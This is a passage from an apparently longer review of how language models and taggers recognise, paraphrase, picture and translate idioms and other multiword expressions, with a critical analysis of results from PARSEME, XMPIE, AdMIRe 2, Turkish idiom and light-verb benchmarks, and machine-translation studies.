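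| Sahara-Tokenizers | trained tagger | 48.39 | 59.24 | 65.91 | 24.92 | 16.68 |
| IPN | Qwen3 32B, further trained on the task | 28.40 | 35.94 | 44.71 | 36.14 | 9.62 |
| Baseline | gpt-oss, instructions only | 23.25 | 32.64 | 35.23 | 29.15 | 7.99 |
| MorphoFiltered-Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and a filter | 17.14 | 28.32 | 14.86 | 11.18 | 9.83 |

The winner, MTLB-STRUCT, dates from 2020. Scholivet and colleagues take this as a sign that modern language models have made little progress at finding expressions, though they add that the tight schedule may have kept teams from building anything complex. The evidence for their view is thin, because nobody entered the strongest models of the time and the organisers kept the baseline's instructions simple. They also give the baseline model as the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss in their text and the 120-billion one in their tables, so it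 isn't clear which one they used.

Both taggers build on multilingual BERT, which almost never supplied the missing half of a Brazilian compound. After training on annotated text, they scored 37.70 and 44.29 on Brazilian Portuguese in this contest, compared with 24.34 for gpt-oss. The two tests use different phrases, but the contrast shows how well a model can recognize expressions in text without knowing many of them.

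The systems had particular trouble with expressions interrupted by other words. Sahara-Tokenizers and the Gemini system found none of these. The baseline found 4% of them, compared with 40% of the uninterrupted expressions. A program then searches the original sentence for the phrases in the baseline's answers, so some of the loss may come from that step and not from the model.

### Expressions that the annotators never marked in the training data

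The organisers call an expression "seen" if the annotators marked it at least once in the data that teams could use for training and tuning, and "unseen" otherwise. They compare dictionary forms regardless of order, so *fait partie* and *font partie* count as the same expression. MTLB-STRUCT scored an F1 of 77.49 on seen expressions and 23.75 on unseen ones. Among the seen expressions, it scored 81.36 on those in exactly the same form as in training and 64.04 on those in a new form.

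"Unseen" means only that an expression was absent from the annotated sentences. Many of these expressions may have appeared in the ordinary text that multilingual BERT had already learned from, so the 54-point drop doesn't measure missing vocabulary. It shows that the tagger relies heavily on the phrases annotated in its training data and is poor at recognising new ones as fixed.

The distinction between seen and unseen expressions matters much less for a prompted model, which never trained on the annotated sentences. The baseline found 35% of the seen expressions and 29% of the unseen ones, more of the unseen ones than either tagger found. It may still do better on seen expressions because those that appear in both training and test data tend to be common.

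The baseline's score was lower because it marked too many phrases, including more than eleven wrong ones for each unseen expression it found. Nearly all of a system's wrong guesses fall into the unseen group, because a wrong guess rarely matches a phrase that the annotators had marked elsewhere. This is why the baseline's precision was 77% on seen expressions and 8% on unseen ones. A phrase counts as wrong if the annotators' guidelines exclude it, so some of these errors reflect the same problem that prompted models had with SemanticQA's labels.

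### The strongest and weakest languages

The next table gives exact-match F1 for the three languages with the highest best scores and the three with the lowest.

| Language | Best system | MTLB-STRUCT | Baseline (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 85.65 | 82.27 | 31.02 |
| Polish | 83.67 | 81.68 | 24.73 |
| Persian | 82.81 | 82.81 | 31.12 |
| Dutch | 27.33 | 24.15 | 24.29 |
| Egyptian | 18.97 | 18.13 | 4.56 |
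| Ancient Greek | 11.12 | 1.76 | 11.12 |

The organisers suggest the amount of training data as the explanation. Ancient Greek had none, and Egyptian and Dutch had the least of the others, with 103 and 133 annotated expressions. The baseline's results support this explanation. It didn't use the training data, and its F1 was between 19 and 32 in 14 of the 17 languages. It scored almost the same in Dutch as in Polish, but if Dutch expressions were unusually hard to recognise, it should have scored lower in Dutch.

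Georgian is one of the three exceptions, but the baseline's F1 of 1.33 is a poor measure of how well it handles the language. The test set has around 40,000 sentences and only about 500 marked expressions. The baseline found 36% of them, about the same share as in other languages, but it marked some 26,000 phrases in total. Scholivet and colleagues suspect that the Georgian annotators may have read the guidelines differently. The weakest languages also include two that have not been spoken for many centuries, and for Egyptian, a shortage of ordinary text may matter as much as a shortage of annotations.

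### Rewriting a sentence without its idiom

The contest's second track tests knowledge more directly. A system has to rewrite a sentence to remove one unmarked idiom while keeping the meaning. For example, *le point de vue de la réalisatrice* ("the director's point of view") could become *la perspective de la réalisatrice*. At least one of the idiom's words has to disappear, so a system can't explain *peine de mort* ("death penalty") as a punishment that causes *la mort*. The test has 1,742 sentences in 14 languages, the same ones as in the first track except Dutch, Ancient Greek and Egyptian.

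The automatic score is BERTScore against one or two paraphrases by native speakers, or zero if the idiom's words are all still there. For four languages, people also rated the answers from 0 to 3 for the idiom's meaning (m), the meaning of the rest (r), and grammar and naturalness (g). The meaning of the idiom counts double:

manual score = 100 × (2m + r + g) / 12

A fluent rewrite that gets the idiom completely wrong but keeps everything else therefore scores 50.

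| Language | gpt-oss, automatic | gpt-oss, manual | Best other system, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 77.55 | 72.70 | 79.25 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 80.21 | 55.88 | 38.23 |
| Romanian | 74.74 | 46.17 | 77.31 |
| Georgian | 63.99 | 24.22 | 3.39 |

The organisers report a correlation of 0.92 between the automatic and human scores, but the automatic score is still misleading in places. It is higher for gpt-oss in Portuguese than in French, whereas human raters scored the model 17 points lower in Portuguese. BERTScore is higher for answers that resemble the original sentence. One French system that replaced the idiom with a single word and changed nothing else had the highest automatic score (93.90) but ranked third of four with the human raters.

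A model that wrote good Georgian but got the idiom wrong would score 50, so the model that scored 24 must often have left the idiom in place or written poor Georgian. Only one person rated the Georgian answers. The best system in Romanian used a trained tagger to find the idiom and then had GPT-4o rewrite the sentence. It beat gpt-oss by 31 points, but GPT-4o is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much finding the idiom first helped. Separate ratings of the idiom's meaning, if published, would be the best evidence on vocabulary from this track.

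### XMPIE: one list of idioms in 34 languages

The PARSEME languages each have their own sentences and expressions, so a difference in scores between two languages can come from the items. *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, by Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues, presents XMPIE, a dataset for 34 languages and regional varieties that starts from a single list of English expressions. Working from this list, 78 native or highly fluent speakers looked for idioms in their own languages with the same meanings. "Bad apple" is *çürük elma* ("rotten apple") in Turkish and "lousy sheep" in Ukrainian. "Chocolate teapot", which means a useless thing, is a "basin without bottom" in Brazil and a "plaster on a wooden leg" in Portugal.

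Some English expressions have counterparts in most of the languages, such as "black market" (90%) and "cash cow" (87%). Others, such as "box office", often have none, so speakers use a single word or a plain description instead. A language can also have several idioms for one English idiom, or use the same idiom where English has several. Catalan, for example, uses *peix gros* for both "big fish" and "big cheese".

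The dataset's roughly 10,000 items consist of 3,054 expressions and 7,040 pictures. At five pictures per expression, there are enough pictures for about 1,400 expressions. Contributors made them with an image generator. The five pictures show the idiomatic meaning, something related to it, the literal meaning, something related to that, and something unrelated. For "green fingers", the idiomatic picture has to suggest skill in gardening, and the literal one has to show fingers that are green.

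### Scoring a ranking of five pictures

A system ranks the five pictures by how well they match the expression. Besides top-1 accuracy, the researchers use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives each picture a value g and counts it for less the lower it is in the ranking:

DCG = g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + g₃ / log₂ 4 + g₄ / log₂ 5 + g₅ / log₂ 6

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

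If a sentence shows that the expression is idiomatic, the idiomatic picture scores 1, the picture related to the idiomatic meaning scores 0.5 and the others score 0. Without a sentence, either meaning is possible, so the idiomatic and literal pictures each score 1, the two related pictures each score 0.5 and the unrelated picture scores 0.

Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues tested EVA-CLIP-18B in five languages. The model embeds text and pictures in the same space. Its only text input was the expression, and it ranked the pictures by their similarity to it. The last row shows the average score of a random order, calculated from the formula.

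| Language | Idiomatic picture first | Literal picture first | Either first | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.0% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 0.954 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 10.0% | 58.0% | 68.0% | 0.910 |
| Ecuadorian Spanish | 37.5% | 23.4% | 60.9% | 0.896 |
| Chinese | 14.0% | 31.6% | 45.6% | 0.877 |
| Turkish | 14.3% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 0.876 |
| Random order | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.844 |

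Even the worst possible order gets an NDCG score of 0.66, so the Turkish and Chinese results are only a little above chance, although the researchers describe the scores as consistently high. In Turkish, the model put one of the two right pictures first slightly less often than a random order would. The percentages suggest a set of only 56 Turkish items, so this difference from chance is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the model understood the Turkish words, let alone the idioms.

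In English, the model understood the words and took them literally. A literal reading is acceptable when there is no sentence to show which meaning applies, but it suggests that the model links the phrase more strongly to its separate words than to its meaning as a whole.

Spanish is the only language in which the idiomatic picture came first more often. This may have more to do with the expressions than with the model. The Spanish items that the model ranked perfectly include *vacaciones sin descanso* ("holidays without rest") and *premio académico* ("academic award"). These phrases describe their meaning in plain words, so a literal reading is enough to find the idiomatic picture.

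XMPIE could show whether a model that interprets an expression correctly in one language fails on its counterpart in another, but the published results don't follow any one expression across languages. They give averages for each language and a few perfect rankings, such as those for "ghost town" in English, *mercado de pulgas* ("flea market") in Brazilian Portuguese and *büyük resim* ("big picture") in Turkish.

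### AdMIRe 2: the same pictures with a sentence

*MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest called AdMIRe 2, which used part of XMPIE. Each item includes a sentence that shows whether the expression is idiomatic or literal, and systems rank either the pictures or written captions for them. Teams had training data only for English and Portuguese, and did not learn which 15 languages the test covered until it began.

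*LST at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni, 2026) describes the system that finished second on the leaderboard. GPT-4o, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek each ranked the captions, and a majority vote combined their answers. The system put the right caption first most often in Brazilian Portuguese (53%) and Russian (51%), and least often in Uzbek (32%), Igbo (33%), Ecuadorian Spanish (35%) and Chinese (36%). A random order would put it first 20% of the time.

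These scores are a poor measure of vocabulary. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 91% of Chinese idioms in the six-language study, though that study used different idioms and a different format. Here, in Chinese, the three models together got 29% of the idiomatic uses right and 46% of the literal ones. A literal use doesn't require knowing the idiom, so a model that misses more than half of them must be failing for some other reason. The captions may describe their pictures too vaguely, or the related picture may often fit about as well as the intended one.

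In another experiment on the Chinese items, Qiu and colleagues had the models first decide whether an expression was used idiomatically and then pick captions by comparing them in pairs. Accuracy rose from 29% to 33% on idiomatic uses and fell from 46% to 41% on literal ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

The results from the first contest look much better. According to *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025), its best systems matched human performance in English and Portuguese. But its main Portuguese test was tiny, with percentages that fit a set of 13 items. The best caption-ranking system got 92% on that test and 56% on a larger Portuguese set, close to the 53% for Brazilian Portuguese in AdMIRe 2. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the second contest is much harder, but for Portuguese at least, the small first test may account for most of the difference.

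Each language's contributors chose their own idioms and made their own pictures, so differences in the idioms or the pictures could explain the gap between Russian and Uzbek. Testing native speakers on the same items would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

### Turkish idioms, common and rare

Çavuşoğlu and Çöltekin (2026) chose the idioms for *An Idiom Benchmark for Turkish* by frequency, which few other tests have done. They collected 10,970 idioms from online dictionaries, looked them up in a large collection of web text, and picked 200 from different frequency ranges. About 30% of the 200 don't occur in the collection.

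Çavuşoğlu wrote up to four sentences for each idiom. *Burnu sürtülmek* literally means to have one's nose scraped, and idiomatically to learn a lesson the hard way. The first sentence uses it idiomatically, about leaving someone behind because he wouldn't listen. The second says the same in plain words. The third looks similar but doesn't follow from the first, and the fourth is about a nose literally scraped by a closing door.

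The models did two yes-or-no tasks, where chance is 50%. In the first, they judged whether a sentence contained an idiom used figuratively. Llama 3 70B got 61.4% right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.9% and GPT-4o 59.4%, while the smallest models scored about chance. In the second, they judged whether the plain sentence or the similar one followed from the idiomatic one. None of the six models did clearly better than chance, and the best scored 54.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

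The second result probably has more to do with the question's format than with Turkish. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 72% of Turkish idioms in the six-language study. In this test, the models had to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction", but some of the similar sentences are irrelevant, so neither label fits them. The larger models also leaned heavily towards "entailment".

The effect of frequency is more informative. The large models scored at chance on the idioms that don't occur in the web collection. Judging from their average, they got about 65% of the others right in the first task. We would expect this if the models haven't learned rare idioms, but only about 60 idioms are missing from the collection, and most Turks may not know some of them either.

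### Turkish light verbs, with and without examples

Karakaş and Şimşek asked models whether each of 147 Turkish sentences contained a light-verb construction. Of these sentences, 49 did, 49 used the same verbs literally and 49 were unrelated. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Yes to light verbs (correct) | Yes to literal uses (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
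| GPT-OSS 20B | none | 6.1% | 0% |
| | one of each kind per verb | 83.7% | 26.5% |
| | several | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | none | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| | one of each kind per verb | 49.0% | 0% |
| | several | 71.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0% | 4.1% |
| | one of each kind per verb | 87.8% | 71.4% |
| | several | 87.8% | 38.8% |
| BERTurk, larger token list | trained classifier | 79.6% | 18.4% |

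Without examples, the three language models answered no for almost every sentence. Two thirds of the sentences contain no light verb, so GPT-OSS still got 66.7% of all the sentences right, the same as always answering no, and an overall score would have hidden the failure.

With examples, GPT-OSS went from recognising 3 of the 49 constructions to 41 or 42. It can't have learned the Turkish phrases from the prompt, because the test sentences weren't among the examples. The examples showed it what the question meant and made it more likely to say yes. Llama also said yes to most of the literal sentences, so its 87.8% is weak evidence that it recognises the constructions. The gap between the two columns is a better measure, as with real and invented idioms.

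BERTurk did about as well as the best prompted models. It was trained on tens of thousands of Turkish sentences that the researchers labelled with the help of existing grammatical annotations. Karakaş and Şimşek don't conclude that BERT models are more capable in general. Training on the label helps with a narrow classification task, as it did for the taggers in PARSEME. The scores measure how well a model applies a grammatical label, so they are weak evidence about its vocabulary.

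### What verbal expressions cost in translation

To translate a phrase correctly, a system has to use its meaning, and errors affect people who can't read the original. One system translated "He's dead to the world", said of someone fast asleep, into Chinese as "He is already dead". Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, measured how common such errors are. They had eight systems translate English sentences into Chinese, Czech, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Some sentences contained verbal idioms, verb-particle constructions or light-verb constructions, and 2,000 contained none of these.

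Two programs rated the translations without comparing them with human translations. One, MetricX, scores translations from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Sentences with verbal multiword expressions generally got worse ratings. The loss in quality was largest for idioms, smaller for verb-particle constructions and smallest for light verbs, so it was larger for the types whose meaning is harder to derive from their words. Differences in the sentences' readability didn't explain the loss.

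A smaller check added two OpenAI models and used 100 sentences of each kind. The figures show how many MetricX points worse the translations were than translations of ordinary sentences, averaged over Chinese, Czech, German and Russian.

| Expression | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal idioms | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Verb-particle constructions | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
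| Light-verb constructions | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.1 did clearly worse only on idioms. The researchers warn that the sample is small, and newer models have since replaced both OpenAI models.

The rating programs are also language models and may not recognize every idiom. As a check, the team used human ratings of the top four systems for each language in the yearly WMT translation contests from 2017 to 2024. Sentences with verbal expressions also got lower human ratings, though less consistently. The drop was smaller for professional translations, which suggests that these sentences aren't much harder to translate well.

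An earlier version of the study also tested a remedy that a later version leaves out. Before translation, Llama 3.3 70B replaced the expression with plain words, so that "spill the beans" became "reveal the secret". The fairest comparison rates the translations with and without this step against the original sentence. The table shows the improvement in MetricX points for sentences with idioms; a minus sign means the translation got worse.

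| System | Chinese | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 1.87 | 3.21 | 2.39 | 1.54 |
| M2M100 | 1.29 | 1.63 | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.18 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Google Translate | −0.15 | 0.49 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

Opus-MT and M2M100, the weaker of the four translators, gained most. Google Translate gained only in Czech, its worst of the four languages. For light verbs, the plain wording usually made translations slightly worse. There was little to fix, since replacing "gave a speech" with "delivered a speech" hardly changes the sentence.

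Of the three kinds of expression, idioms give the best evidence of a vocabulary gap in translation. If a system translates an idiom badly on its own but well once the idiom is explained, it was missing the meaning of the phrase. The test doesn't show this gap for Google Translate, because most of its remaining errors on idioms persisted when Llama supplied the meaning. Llama's paraphrases may have lost some of the sense, or Google Translate may have interpreted the English idiom correctly but lacked a natural way to put it in the other language.
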